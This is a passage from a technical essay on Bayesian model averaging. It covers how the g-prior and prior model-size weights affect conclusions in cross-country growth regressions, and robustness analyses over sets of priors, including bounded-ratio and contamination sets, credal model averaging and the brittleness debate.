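If the two regressions fit equally well, the second term is 1, so adding one variable multiplies the marginal likelihood by √(g ÷ (1 + g)), or about √g when g is small. The one-effect formula gives the same result, because a g-prior on a single coefficient has a width of v = 1/√g standard errors.

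For data on 88 countries with 67 candidate variables, Ley and Steel calculate that adding a useless variable to a regression multiplies its marginal likelihood by 0.107 if g = 1/n and by 0.015 if g = 1/k². If the regression has an R² of 0.75, a new variable has to raise it to 0.763 with g = 1/n, or 0.773 with g = 1/k², to keep the marginal likelihood from falling. The difference compounds with each added variable, so switching from one value of g to the other changes the odds between two regressions that fit equally well by a factor of about 19,000 if one has five more variables.

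The formula also implies that when two regressions have the same number of variables, the one with the higher R² has the higher marginal likelihood for every g. If the prior weights also depend only on the number of variables, the most probable six-variable regression is the same for every g. The choice among such priors affects only how much better the fit must be to justify another variable.

### How two different priors came to agree

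The prior weights also affect the cost of another variable. Suppose the analyst fixes one inclusion rate for all k candidates, so that the expected number of variables is m and the rate is m/k. Adding a variable then multiplies a regression's prior weight by m ÷ (k − m). At equal fit, its posterior weight changes by a factor of about

√g × m ÷ (k − m)

A small g can therefore offset a large expected model size m. The table applies this formula to the 41-variable growth data and adds two of Ley and Steel's results. Setting m to 20.5, half the number of candidate variables, is the same as giving every model equal prior weight.

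| g | Expected number of variables | Factor for one more variable | Average number after seeing the data | Inclusion probability of the Hindu share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k² | 7 | 0.005 | 6.3 | 0.07 |
| 1/n | 7 | 0.024 | 9.2 | 0.06 |
| 1/k² | 20.5 | 0.024 | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| 1/n | 20.5 | 0.118 | 19.8 | 0.97 |

The two middle rows come from different priors but have the same combined factor, and their results are similar throughout. Each of the 32 inclusion probabilities that Ley and Steel list differs by at most 0.11 between the two rows.

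This coincidence misled economists for a time. Fernandez, Ley and Steel had used g = 1/k² with equal weights. In 2004, Xavier Sala-i-Martin, Gernot Doppelhofer and Ronald Miller used a different method with an expected size of seven, which they said limited the effect of prior information. Their method contains no explicit g, but Ley and Steel show that its large-sample approximation amounts to setting g = 1/n. Other economists noticed that the two methods gave similar inclusion probabilities on the same data, which looked like evidence that the prior mattered little. Ley and Steel call the agreement a fluke, and the last row of the table shows that the prior matters a great deal.

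Eicher and colleagues object that the similarity has a theoretical explanation. They derive the trade-off between g and the inclusion rate, and calculate that with 72 countries and 41 candidates the two priors match exactly at an expected size of 7.03. With 88 countries and 67 candidates, the matching size would be 8.2. The formula explains why the results agree, although Sala-i-Martin and colleagues did not choose seven to match the other prior. Agreement between two analyses is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless their priors also differ in the combined factor.

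### Eight priors on three sets of growth data

Ley and Steel's eight priors combine the two values of g with two expected model sizes m (seven or half of the k candidate variables) and with either a fixed or an uncertain inclusion rate. For the uncertain rate they use the distribution Beta(1, (k − m)/m), which becomes the Jeffreys model prior when m is half of k. The table shows the results for the 41-variable data.

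| Inclusion rate | Expected size | g | Average size after seeing the data | Variables in best model | Weight of best model | Models holding half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7 | 1/n | 9.2 | 9 | 0.91% | 1,461 |
| Fixed | 7 | 1/k² | 6.3 | 6 | 6.22% | 40 |
| Fixed | 20.5 | 1/n | 19.8 | 20 | 0.21% | 9,348 |
| Fixed | 20.5 | 1/k² | 9.9 | 10 | 1.24% | 1,598 |
| Uncertain | 7 | 1/n | 10.8 | 10 | 0.65% | 3,569 |
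| Uncertain | 7 | 1/k² | 5.7 | 5 | 5.61% | 27 |
| Uncertain | 20.5 | 1/n | 12.9 | 10 | 0.54% | 5,489 |
| Uncertain | 20.5 | 1/k² | 6.0 | 6 | 5.21% | 36 |

With these data, the number of models an analyst would have to take seriously ranges from 27 to more than 9,000, depending on the prior. The larger figure is probably too low. It counts the 9,348 models that account for half of the probability found by Ley and Steel's random search, and they estimate that the search visited models with only 18% of the total probability under that prior.

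The third row also shows how strongly a fixed inclusion rate can keep the expected number of variables near its prior value. The analyst expects 20.5 variables before seeing the data, with a standard deviation of 3.2, and 19.8 afterwards. The penalty of 0.118 per variable is too mild to overcome a prior that gives small models very little weight.

Many claims about which variables cause growth depend on the same choice. With g = 1/n and a fixed inclusion rate, raising only the expected model size from 7 to 20.5 changed some other inclusion probabilities about as much as that of the Hindu share. The probability rose from 0.04 to 0.95 for the size of the labour force and from 0.02 to 0.91 for enrolment in higher education. It fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for the number of years that a country's economy had been open.

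Ley and Steel repeated the exercise on two other data sets. Winford Masanjala and Chris Papageorgiou built the first to study growth in Africa, and it has 93 countries and 54 candidates. The second, from Sala-i-Martin and colleagues, has 88 countries and 67 candidates. The table shows the range of results across the eight priors.

| Candidate variables | Variables in best model | Weight of best model | Models holding half the probability |
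|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 5 to 20 | 0.21% to 6.22% | 27 to 9,348 |
| 54 | 4 to 19 | 0.49% to 10.70% | 23 to 3,038 |
| 67 | 2 to 13 | 1.43% to 66.42% | 1 to 744 |

The differences between priors also persisted when Ley and Steel repeatedly left out a random 15% of the countries. Inclusion probabilities varied a good deal between subsamples, but changing the prior still shifted them in much the same way.

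### A dominant model that depends on the prior

The list of 67 candidate variables produced the most concentrated results, even though it has the most possible models. With g = 1/k² and an uncertain inclusion rate, one regression had 66% of the probability when the expected model size was 7 and 64% when it was 33.5. That regression contains only two variables, malaria prevalence and an indicator for East Asian countries. An analyst who ran either version, or both, would probably consider the question settled.

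Yet the same regression had less than 0.25% of the probability when Ley and Steel fixed the inclusion rate at one half, without changing g or the expected size. The leading model then had six variables and 6.6% of the probability.

The prior weights explain the reversal. When the expected size is 33.5, the uncertain-rate prior is the same as the Jeffreys model prior. It gives each of the 2,211 two-variable regressions about 45,000 times the weight of each of the nearly 100 million six-variable ones. The six-variable model fits better, but not by enough to offset this difference.

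A hypothesis with a posterior weight of 64% keeps its lead only if the prior odds shift against it by less than a factor of 1.8, and common default priors differ by far more than that. A dominant hypothesis is robust only if it still dominates under the other priors an analyst could reasonably have chosen.

### Effects on prediction

The accuracy of averaged forecasts depends little on the choice among most priors, but some priors can make it much worse. In the 41-variable data, averaged forecasts were about equally accurate under all eight priors. In the 54-variable data, accuracy varied slightly more, with mean scores from 1.70 to 1.87 (lower is better). In the 67-variable data, the mean score was between 1.74 and 1.81 under seven priors, but 2.18 under g = 1/n with equal weights, which was worse than the 2.08 scored by a model with no variables. That model beat the averaged forecast in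 51 of 100 random splits of the data under this prior, and in 10 to 16 under the others.

Relying on the single best model was riskier than averaging forecasts across models. In the 41-variable data, the best model predicted worse than the model with no variables in 35 to 52 of the 100 splits, depending on the prior, while the averaged forecast did so in 6 to 19.

Ley and Steel advise against combining g = 1/n with equal weights. Eicher and colleagues compared 12 parameter priors on the 41-variable data and seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prefer equal weights with a prior that also contains as much information as one observation. However, their prior centres each coefficient on the estimate from the data, whereas Ley and Steel's centres it on zero. Eicher and colleagues acknowledge that one could object to a prior that depends on the data.

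Eicher and colleagues also tested g = 1/n centred on zero. Across 400 random splits, it had the worst average of all 12 priors on two of their three measures of accuracy, so the two teams agree about the prior they both tested. The case for the data-centred version is less secure because, although it did best on two measures, several other priors beat it on the logarithmic score, which Ley and Steel used. Eicher and colleagues discount that result because a few unusual countries can dominate the logarithmic score.

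Their comparison covers a much wider range of widths than Ley and Steel's. With equal weights, the number of variables with inclusion probabilities above one half was 7 for the widest prior (an effective g of about 0.0002), 9 for g = 1/k², 21 or 22 for values near 1/n, and 7 again for the narrowest prior (about 0.7). The Bayes factor in the one-effect example rises and falls in the same way, because a very wide prior puts too much probability on implausibly large effects, while a very narrow one rules out effects as large as the data suggest. The inclusion probability of enrolment in higher education ranged from 0.003 to 0.998. With an expected size of seven, the same parameter priors gave 3 to 10 variables above one half.

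### Making the inclusion rate and g uncertain

If results depend on an arbitrary number, an analyst can give that number its own prior and let the data help determine it. This works well for the inclusion rate. With 41 candidate variables and an expected model size of 7, the prior standard deviation of the number of variables is 2.4 if the rate is fixed and 6.3 if it is uncertain, so the data can move the result more easily. When Ley and Steel used g = 1/k² and an uncertain rate, raising the expected size from 7 to 20.5 changed none of the inclusion probabilities they list by more than 0.05. In the 67-variable data, the 20 best models stayed the same and their order changed only slightly.

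They therefore recommend an uncertain rate with g = 1/k² when the number of candidates is of the same order as the number of observations. This makes the expected size unimportant, but the choice of g still matters. With an uncertain rate and an expected size of seven, moving from g = 1/k² to g = 1/n raised the inclusion probability of the rule of law from 0.15 to 0.56, and that of mining's share of the economy from 0.07 to 0.51. The number of models needed to cover half the probability rose from 27 to 3,569. The results were stable across expected sizes partly because both uncertain-rate priors favour small models, so comparing only those two would not show how much an equal-weights prior changes the answer.

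Liang and colleagues give another reason to treat g as uncertain, which they call the information paradox. If g is fixed, the Bayes factor against the model with no variables approaches a ceiling of (1 + 1/g)^((n − 1 − d)/2) as the R² of a regression with d variables and n observations approaches 1, when it should grow without limit. With five observations, one variable and g = 1/n, even a perfect fit gives a Bayes factor of only about 15. With 72 countries and five variables, the ceiling is around 10⁶¹, so the paradox matters for very small samples but not for growth regressions.

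*Mixtures of g-priors for Bayesian Model Averaging with Economic Applications* (Ley and Steel, 2012) compares 14 priors on g, along with the two fixed values. When both g and the inclusion rate are uncertain, the penalty for size varies much less across models, and the expected size again has little influence. In the 41-variable data, most of the priors on g led to similar inclusion probabilities. The exceptions were a prior concentrated near g = 1/k² and the fixed value 1/k².

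The growth data with 41 candidate variables support values of g between about 1/50 and 1/15, much closer to 1/n than to 1/k². In the 67-variable data, the Bayes factor in favour of g = 1/n over g = 1/k² is in the hundreds. This weakens the case for g = 1/k², which the same economists had recommended earlier. But a prior that suits the data on average can still be poor at identifying the right model. In simulations with 100 observations and seven real variables among 40 candidates, the true model had a typical posterior weight of 36% with g = 1/k² and 13% with g = 1/n. With 50 observations, its typical weight was no more than 0.1% under either value.

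The analyst still has to choose the prior on g, and that choice can matter a great deal. Ley and Steel simulated data in which none of 15 candidate variables had any effect. With 50 observations, the posterior weight of the model with no variables was typically 90% under one prior on g and 8% under a version of Liang and colleagues' hyper-g prior. Even with 10,000 observations, the correct model's weight was still only 8% under that version, compared with 99% under several other priors.

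The one-effect formula suggests why. The hyper-g prior does not depend on the number of observations, and it leaves substantial probability on parameter priors so narrow that every coefficient is close to zero. A regression with useless variables then makes almost the same predictions as a model without them, so it is barely penalized. Liang and colleagues also proposed hyper-g/n, a version that scales with the number of observations. In the same simulations, it gave the correct model a probability of 44% with 50 observations and 98% with 10,000.

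Ley and Steel recommend two priors on g, the hyper-g/n prior and their own wide distribution based on the larger of n and k², because neither showed "any truly bad behaviour" in their tests. This is a sensible standard for a default, but good performance on the few problems they tested does not guarantee good performance on others.

### Choosing the weights and the parameter priors together

Dellaportas and colleagues take a different approach. Widening the parameter priors by a factor c divides the marginal likelihood of a model with d parameters by c^d, so they multiply the model's prior weight by the same amount:

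P(M) ∝ p(M) × c^d

Here c is the width of the parameter prior relative to one with as much information as a single observation, and p(M) is a baseline weight that the analyst chooses separately. The two powers of c cancel, so once the priors are wide, their width no longer affects the posterior weights.

In the one-effect example, suppose there are 100 observations and the baseline weights are equal. A prior with the information of one observation has a width of 10 standard errors. Without the adjustment, the posterior odds in favour of an effect fall from 8.6 at that width to 0.90 at 100 standard errors and 0.09 at 1,000. With the adjustment, the odds are 8.6, 9.0 and 9.0.

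Widening a prior ordinarily moves probability from plausible values to implausible ones. The joint rule instead increases the model's total weight, so in effect it adds prior probability for large effects without taking any away from small ones. However, the resulting prior weights can be hard to believe. In the example, a width of 1,000 standard errors gives prior odds of 100 to 1 in favour of an effect.

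The rule adjusts the models' prior weights so that the analyst can choose a parameter prior whose width suits the estimates. Without this adjustment, a wide prior leaves the estimates alone but heavily penalises larger models, while a prior narrow enough to avoid that penalty may pull their estimates towards zero more than the analyst wants. Dellaportas and colleagues tested the rule on the electricity output of a mill, with wind speed and three simulated variables closely correlated with it as candidate predictors. Equal prior weights gave worse predictions once the parameter priors became extremely wide, but with the adjusted weights, predictions stayed at their best for any large width.

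Dellaportas and colleagues also simulated 50 observations that depended on two of 15 candidate variables. With equal weights and a g-prior, the posterior weights of the leading models changed greatly with the width of the parameter priors. With the adjusted weights, the same model ranked first whenever the prior was wider than one worth a single observation, but that model included an irrelevant third variable along with the two real ones.

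The last example uses real prior knowledge. It compares four models of how obesity, hypertension and alcohol consumption are related in 491 people. Earlier research had suggested that hypertension and alcohol consumption were associated, and had estimated how strongly. With equal weights on the models and a standard default parameter prior, the model with no associations had a posterior probability of 0.66. When the parameter prior included the earlier estimates, that model's probability fell to 0.08, and the probability of the model with only the association between hypertension and alcohol rose to 0.92.

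With the adjusted weights, the model with no associations had a posterior probability between 0.67 and 0.69 under all four parameter priors. Dellaportas and colleagues present this as a success, and the results no longer depend on the parameter prior. However, the rule lowers the prior weight of any model whose parameters have a narrow prior, and a prior based on precise earlier estimates is narrow. When the parameter prior included such estimates, the model with only the hypertension–alcohol association received a prior weight of two in a million. Researchers who used that parameter prior because they already believed in the association would be unlikely to accept that weight.

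The adjustment is therefore most useful when the parameter priors are wide for lack of knowledge, and least suitable when they are narrow because the analyst has real information about the parameters. Dellaportas and colleagues offer it as a possible default and accept that it may be inappropriate in some situations. The adjustment also leaves the baseline weights p(M) to the analyst. If these are equal, a long list of candidate models gets no correction for multiplicity, and near-duplicate variables still gain weight because they are counted separately.

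## Bounds on conclusions over a set of priors

Every rule for choosing priors leaves the analyst something to decide, and Ley and Steel's comparison of eight priors shows how much those decisions can matter. Global robustness analysis covers a whole set of priors at once, so it can account for priors that a comparison of eight leaves out. The analyst specifies all the priors that seem reasonable, then finds the lowest and highest posterior probability that any of them gives. If the range is narrow, the conclusion holds under all of those priors.

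*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) places this method within imprecise probability, the study of probabilities that need not be single numbers, and traces the idea to George Boole and John Maynard Keynes. One motive is that people rarely hold exact probabilities. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) quotes Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, who conceded in 1954 that "an aura of vagueness is attached to many judgements of personal probability".

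### Multiplying each weight by a limited factor

One simple set starts from a base prior and lets the analyst multiply each prior weight by any factor between 1/c and c, before rescaling the weights to add up to one. Call this the bounded-ratio set. Raising a hypothesis's own weight always helps it, and raising a rival's weight always hurts it. Its posterior weight is therefore highest when its own prior weight goes up by c and every other weight goes down by c, which multiplies its odds against all its rivals by c². The lowest value comes from doing the reverse. If p is the posterior weight under the base prior, then

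lowest = p ÷ (p + c²(1 − p))

highest = c²p ÷ (c²p + 1 − p)

With c = 2, a posterior weight of 0.01 can range from 0.0025 to 0.039, and a weight of 0.90 can range from 0.69 to 0.97. The analyst can calculate these bounds from p alone, without rerunning the analysis.

The formulas also apply to any group of hypotheses. In the schooling and trade example with c = 2, the inclusion probability ranges from 0.89 to 0.99 for schooling and from 0.25 to 0.84 for trade. Either of the two leading models can rank first, but the averaged forecast stays between 3.00% and 3.16%.

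Two hypotheses can have overlapping posterior ranges and still keep the same order under every prior in the set, because their order depends on the ratio of their posterior weights. Suppose A has a posterior weight of 0.02 and B has 0.004. With c = 2, A's weight ranges from 0.005 to 0.075 and B's from 0.001 to 0.016. These ranges overlap, but A is five times as probable as B under the base prior, and no prior in the set can change their odds by more than a factor of four, so A always ranks above B.

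The limits can differ between hypotheses. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) gives the general form, called a density ratio class, in which each hypothesis's weight has its own lower limit l and upper limit u. The prior odds between hypotheses i and j then lie between lᵢ/uⱼ and uᵢ/lⱼ. These limits can also allow for doubt about parameter priors. If a hypothesis has five parameters with priors that are already wide, and each prior could reasonably be half or twice as wide, its marginal likelihood could then be up to 32 times higher or lower, which limits of 1/32 and 32 on its weight would cover.

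### Moving part of the prior anywhere

Another common set, the ε-contamination set, contains every prior made by reducing each hypothesis's probability under the base prior by a fraction ε, then redistributing the freed probability in any way, to one hypothesis or to many. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* credits this set to Berger and Berliner (1986).

A hypothesis reaches its highest posterior weight when it receives all the freed probability, and its lowest when the rival that best accounts for the data receives it. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give the resulting bounds, which they attribute to Huber in 1973:

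highest = (p + e r) ÷ (1 + e r)

lowest = p ÷ (1 + e s)

Here e = ε ÷ (1 − ε), r is the hypothesis's posterior weight divided by its prior weight, and s is the largest such ratio among its rivals.

When ε = 0.1, e = 1/9. Among 1,000 hypotheses with equal prior weights, one with a posterior weight of 0.01 has r = 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 10, so its posterior weight can rise to 0.53. If there are only two hypotheses, again with equal prior weights, one with the same posterior weight has r = 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, so its posterior weight can rise only to 0.012.

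The table compares the two sets. In the 0.01 rows for lists of 1,000 or more, the strongest rival is assumed to have a posterior weight of 0.01 as well. In all the 0.90 rows, one rival has the remaining 0.10.

| Posterior weight | Number of hypotheses | Bounded ratio, c = 2 | Contamination, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.0025 to 0.039 | 0.008 to 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0025 to 0.039 | 0.005 to 0.53 |
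| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.0025 to 0.039 | 0.00001 to 0.999 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.07 to 0.999 |

Contamination is the milder of the two disturbances when there are two hypotheses, but with a thousand it can overturn a conclusion in favor of a hypothesis that has 90% of the posterior probability.

### Why the length of the list matters

Contamination moves a fixed amount of probability, which can be an enormous multiple of a small prior weight. A tenth of the total is a fifth of what each of two hypotheses starts with, but 100 times what each of a thousand starts with. Moving it all to one of N equally weighted hypotheses multiplies that hypothesis's odds against the rest by

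1 + eN

For ε = 0.1, this is 1.2 with two hypotheses, 112 with a thousand and about 111,000 with a million. The bounded-ratio set limits the multiple itself, so the odds can change by a factor of at most c², however many hypotheses there are.

One of N hypotheses needs log₂ N bits of evidence to offset its small prior weight. Choosing a different prior from the contamination set with ε = 0.1 can reduce this requirement to about three bits, whether there are a thousand hypotheses or a billion. Choosing one from the bounded-ratio set with c = 2 can reduce it by at most two bits.

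The choice of the set of priors therefore largely determines how many hypotheses seem to be in contention. In the normal model with a thousand hypotheses and σ = 2, typically about half a dozen rivals could overtake the leader under the bounded-ratio set with c = 2, compared with about 200 under the contamination set with ε = 0.1.

Contamination can also lower the probability of a claim that many hypotheses share. Suppose the claim has a posterior probability of 0.97, and the most probable hypothesis that contradicts it has a posterior probability of 0.003. Contamination with ε = 0.1 can lower the claim's probability to 0.73 if there are a thousand hypotheses with equal prior weight, and to 0.003 if there are a million. Under the bounded-ratio set with c = 2, it stays above 0.89 in both cases.

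The bounded-ratio set suits an analyst who thinks each weight is roughly right but could be off by some factor. The contamination set includes the prior of a person who, before seeing the data, gave a tenth of their probability to one particular hypothesis. Including that prior is reasonable if somebody might really have held it, like the physicist in Berger's Higgs example who had decided in advance to favour one energy channel. But with a million hypotheses, the set includes a million such priors, one favouring each hypothesis, and the upper bound for a hypothesis always comes from the prior that favours it.

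### Fitting the set to the disagreement

The bounded-ratio set has the opposite weakness, because a modest c can leave out priors that statisticians use. In Ley and Steel's 67-variable growth data, one regression had 64% of the probability under the Jeffreys model prior. With c = 2, its probability ranges from 31% to 88%, but equal weights, which this set excludes, gave it less than 0.25%.

A set centred on equal weights would need a c of nearly 4 billion to include both priors, because c² must be at least as large as the factor by which the two priors differ in their odds between any two models. For the model with no variables and a model with 33 variables, that factor is about 10¹⁹. Such a set would allow almost any posterior weight for almost any model. Along with the Jeffreys prior, it would include countless priors that favour arbitrary collections of regressions.

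A better approach is to let the prior vary only in the ways that are in dispute. With contamination, an analyst can restrict where the freed probability goes. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* mentions versions that allow only symmetric, single-peaked distributions. The equivalent for regressions would be to require equal weights for all models of the same size.

If the starting prior is the Jeffreys prior with 41 candidates and ε is 0.1, contamination without the restriction can raise the odds of a given five-variable model against any other model by a factor of 3.5 million. With the restriction, the odds rise by at most a factor of 5.7 against a model of a different size, and not at all against another five-variable model.

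### Credal model averaging

Credal model averaging, which Giorgio Corani and Marco Zaffalon introduced in 2008, uses a restricted set of this kind. It replaces the single prior on the models in Bayesian model averaging with a set of priors, called a credal set. Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, extended it to regressions for yes-or-no outcomes and tested it on a survey of Alpine marmots.

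The survey divided part of an Italian valley into 9,429 cells, each ten metres square, of which 436 contained burrows. There were six candidate variables, such as altitude, slope and soil cover, and therefore 64 possible models. Corani and Mignatti compared three sets of priors:

- a common inclusion rate for all six variables, anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95
- a separate rate for each variable, each anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95
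- a separate rate for each variable, within a range based on the opinions of three people who knew the species or the survey

They left out rates of exactly 0 and 1 because no data can change a prior that is certain which variables belong.

For each cell, the method finds the lowest and highest averaged probability of a burrow over the set. With a common rate, that probability is a ratio of two polynomials in the rate, so the method only has to check the ends of the interval and any turning points between them. Separate rates require a numerical search. The method predicts a burrow if the whole range lies above one half and no burrow if the whole range lies below. If the range includes one half, the method gives both answers, which marks the prediction as prior-dependent.

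The same procedure gives ranges for inclusion probabilities. Four of the variables had an inclusion probability of 1.00 under every prior. The table shows the ranges for the other two.

| Variable | Equal weights | Jeffreys | Common rate | Separate rates | Expert ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the ground | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.39 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Soil cover | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

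Lowering the prior inclusion rate for soil cover from 0.5 to 0.05 would by itself reduce its posterior inclusion probability from 0.97 to about 0.63. Over the set of priors with separate rates, the probability falls as low as 0.55 because the rates for the other variables can vary too.

The narrow expert ranges show only that the priors in the set agree. The range for soil cover excludes the results of both default priors. All three experts thought that soil cover probably mattered, so no prior in the set gives it an inclusion rate below 0.70.

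To test predictions, Corani and Mignatti fitted the models to random samples of 30 to 1,500 cells, drawing 30 samples of each size, and predicted 1,000 other cells each time. With the common rate, 2% to 8% of predictions were prior-dependent. Ordinary averaging with equal weights was right about 60% of the time on those cells, little better than tossing a coin, and more than 90% of the time on the rest. Larger samples left fewer prior-dependent cells. Many more cells were prior-dependent under the set with separate rates than under the other two.

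The drop in accuracy suggests the method finds less trustworthy predictions, but the prior may not be the only cause of the drop. A prediction is most likely to flip when its averaged probability is close to one half, and even a forecaster with a perfect prior would often be wrong about such cells. Corani and Mignatti report that earlier studies could hardly identify the doubtful cases from averaged probabilities alone. A stronger test would compare flagged cells with unflagged ones that have similar averaged probabilities.

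Whether withholding an answer is useful depends on how good the alternative is. Corani and Mignatti imagine one doctor who diagnoses at random and another who always answers "healthy or diseased". If naming both possibilities earns half a point, the two doctors have the same average score, but a cautious hospital should prefer the second, whose results are predictable. Corani and Mignatti therefore gave 0.65 or 0.80 points for a pair of answers that included the correct one, and one point for a correct single answer.

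On both scales, the set with a common rate beat ordinary averaging with equal weights, by a margin that shrank as the samples grew. When an answer of "either" earned 0.65 points, the common-rate set also did best of the three sets. When it earned 0.80, the set with separate rates did best once the samples had about 60 cells or more, because the higher score rewards withholding a definite answer. The best width for the set therefore depends on how much credit "either" should earn.

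Researchers have applied the idea to other kinds of model. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) uses a set of priors to combine simple classifiers, and likewise gives several answers when the most probable one depends on the prior. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses a set of priors over parameters. It trains ten neural networks whose priors have standard deviations from 0.1 to 3.0 and takes the range of their predictions.

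### The brittleness theorems

Some sets of priors that look narrow allow almost any conclusion. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) call this brittleness and summarise two theorems that show it in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. Both theorems apply to data measured on a continuous scale.

In one theorem, the analyst starts with an ordinary model and a prior on its parameters, then allows the model's data distributions to change by an arbitrarily small but nonzero total variation distance. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior estimate of any chosen quantity can then take practically any value it could have under the original model. This holds for any number of observations.

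The other theorem covers an analyst who has a prior for a finite number of features of the unknown distribution, such as its first hundred moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on), but no opinion about the rest. Under weak conditions and with precise enough data, the priors that fit this description again allow almost any posterior estimate. Adding moments to the prior does not prevent this in general, although adding enough of them can if the precision of the measurements is fixed.

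Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, show how this happens with a small example. Each distribution in their model covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has mean θ, with a uniform prior on θ. They set θ = 0.30 and generated four observations, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. The posterior mean of θ is 0.26.

Every distribution with θ below 0.99 can be altered so that its probability density is zero in a narrow interval around each of the four observed values. If the intervals are narrow enough, the distributions hardly change in total variation. But the altered distributions give the observed data a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates them and leaves only values of θ of at least 0.99. This happens even though, with θ = 0.99, the chance of four observations no greater than 0.40 is about 10⁻³⁸.

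With a short list of fixed hypotheses, a small change in the prior has little effect on the conclusion. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag with 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the unfair coin is 0.91. If the person had thought there were 99 fair coins, the answer would still be 0.91.

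Their analysis also shows how the difference arises. Suppose the analyst requires every distribution in the model to give the whole data set a probability between 1/α and α times some reference value. If a claim's highest prior probability over the set is one half, its highest posterior probability in their example is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/α²), which is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. This is the bounded-ratio formula with α in place of c.

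But if the analyst can bound only the probability of each individual observation, to within a factor γ, the odds can change by a factor of up to γ²ⁿ after n observations. A tolerance of 10% for each of 100 observations lets the odds change by a factor of almost 200 million. Uncertainty about the prior weights of fixed hypotheses does not compound in this way, because each weight enters Bayes' rule only once.

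### Whether anyone would hold such priors

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the mathematics but deny that it reveals a weakness in Bayesian inference. They argue that nobody would know where to put the notches before seeing the data, and that even someone who had seen the data would attribute the exact positions of the points to chance, not to gaps in the underlying distribution. They consider the sets too large, because a distribution can be close in total variation even if it rules out the observed data.

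Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a robustness analysis always depends on the data, so accepting this objection would mean rejecting the whole method. They add that the troublesome priors are not isolated, because the number of ways to construct them grows with the number of observations.

The reply is right about the procedure but does not fully answer the objection. In a bounded-ratio set with c = 2, the analyst also picks the worst prior after seeing the data, but somebody could sensibly have held any prior in that set beforehand, which is not true of the notched distributions. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, makes a similar point about a later paper on brittleness. If the set is large enough to include priors concentrated on the extreme values of a quantity, the posterior range will reach those extremes, so reaching them is not evidence about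 robustness. Evans also notes that real measurements have limited precision, so a result that disappears when everything is finite may be a product of the mathematics.

A participant in the online discussion *Comments on "When Bayesian Inference Shatters"?* proposed measuring the distance between two priors by the largest logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they assign. By that measure, a distribution with a notch is far from the original, however narrow the notch, because the notch divides the probability of some observations by an enormous factor. The bounded-ratio set is based on this principle.

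In an update to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) discussed a version of the question they had studied in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014), where the data vary instead of being fixed. The trouble there comes from priors that give no probability to a small region around the truth. The statistician Christian Hennig responded that Bayesians can avoid such priors because they look silly. Owhadi and Scovel agreed for models that contain the truth and have a suitably bounded range of parameters, but maintained that a sensible-looking prior can still be fragile if the model is wrong or the range of parameters is unlimited.

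The two sides disagree less than the word "brittle" suggests. Owhadi and colleagues themselves say that a condition for stable inference would depend on how tightly the analyst can limit the probability of the data. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods. The theorems give no reason to expect extreme fragility for a fixed list of hypotheses with definite predictions. Their lesson is that a set of priors described by total variation or a few averages can include unreasonable priors.

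### Reporting a range

The main argument for reporting a range is that a single posterior probability can look more exact than the judgements behind it. Corani and Mignatti's experts disagreed about whether slope affects where marmots burrow. One gave it a probability of at least 0.70 and another at most 0.10. The combined range of 0.05 to 0.95 shows this uncertainty, whereas its midpoint, 0.50, is also the figure that someone confident of even odds would give.

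A range can be too wide to use, however, and evidence can make it wider. Suppose one coin is fair, so its probability of landing heads is one half, and another has an unknown bias. Someone tosses both and reveals only that they landed the same way up. The probability that the fair coin landed heads now equals the other coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening dilation, and Owhadi and colleagues describe brittleness as an extreme case of it. The new range runs from 0 to 1 only because every possible bias is allowed. If the analyst knows that the other coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the new range is 0.4 to 0.6.

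Another objection is that choosing a set of priors is as arbitrary as choosing one. For example, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* took the priors for its ten-network method from a software package, because the paper that introduced the method did not list them. The networks' task gives no reason to stop the priors' widths at 3.0 instead of 10. But reporting one prior does not avoid the choice, since a single prior is a set with one member. When the set is stated, readers can at least see which alternatives the analyst considered.

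Al-Labadi and Evans avoid the choice for some purposes by ranking hypotheses by the ratio of posterior weight to prior weight. This gives the same order as ranking by marginal likelihood, so it does not depend on the prior weights. But it also ignores real prior knowledge. A far-fetched hypothesis tailored to the data would rank first, however improbable it was beforehand.

Analysts who cannot justify a particular c can instead report how large c must be before the conclusion changes. A hypothesis with 90% of the posterior probability stays above one half unless c exceeds 3. In the schooling and trade example, the leading model can lose first place once c exceeds 1.14, but schooling's inclusion probability cannot fall below one half unless c exceeds 5.7. Readers can then judge whether the prior weights could be wrong by that much.

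## Checks that rerun or reweight the analysis

After a Bayesian comparison, an analyst usually has one prior, one posterior and a few alternative priors that seemed about as reasonable. Some checks that need little computation show how much the conclusions depend on the choice of prior, often without refitting any model.

### Measuring the spread of the posterior

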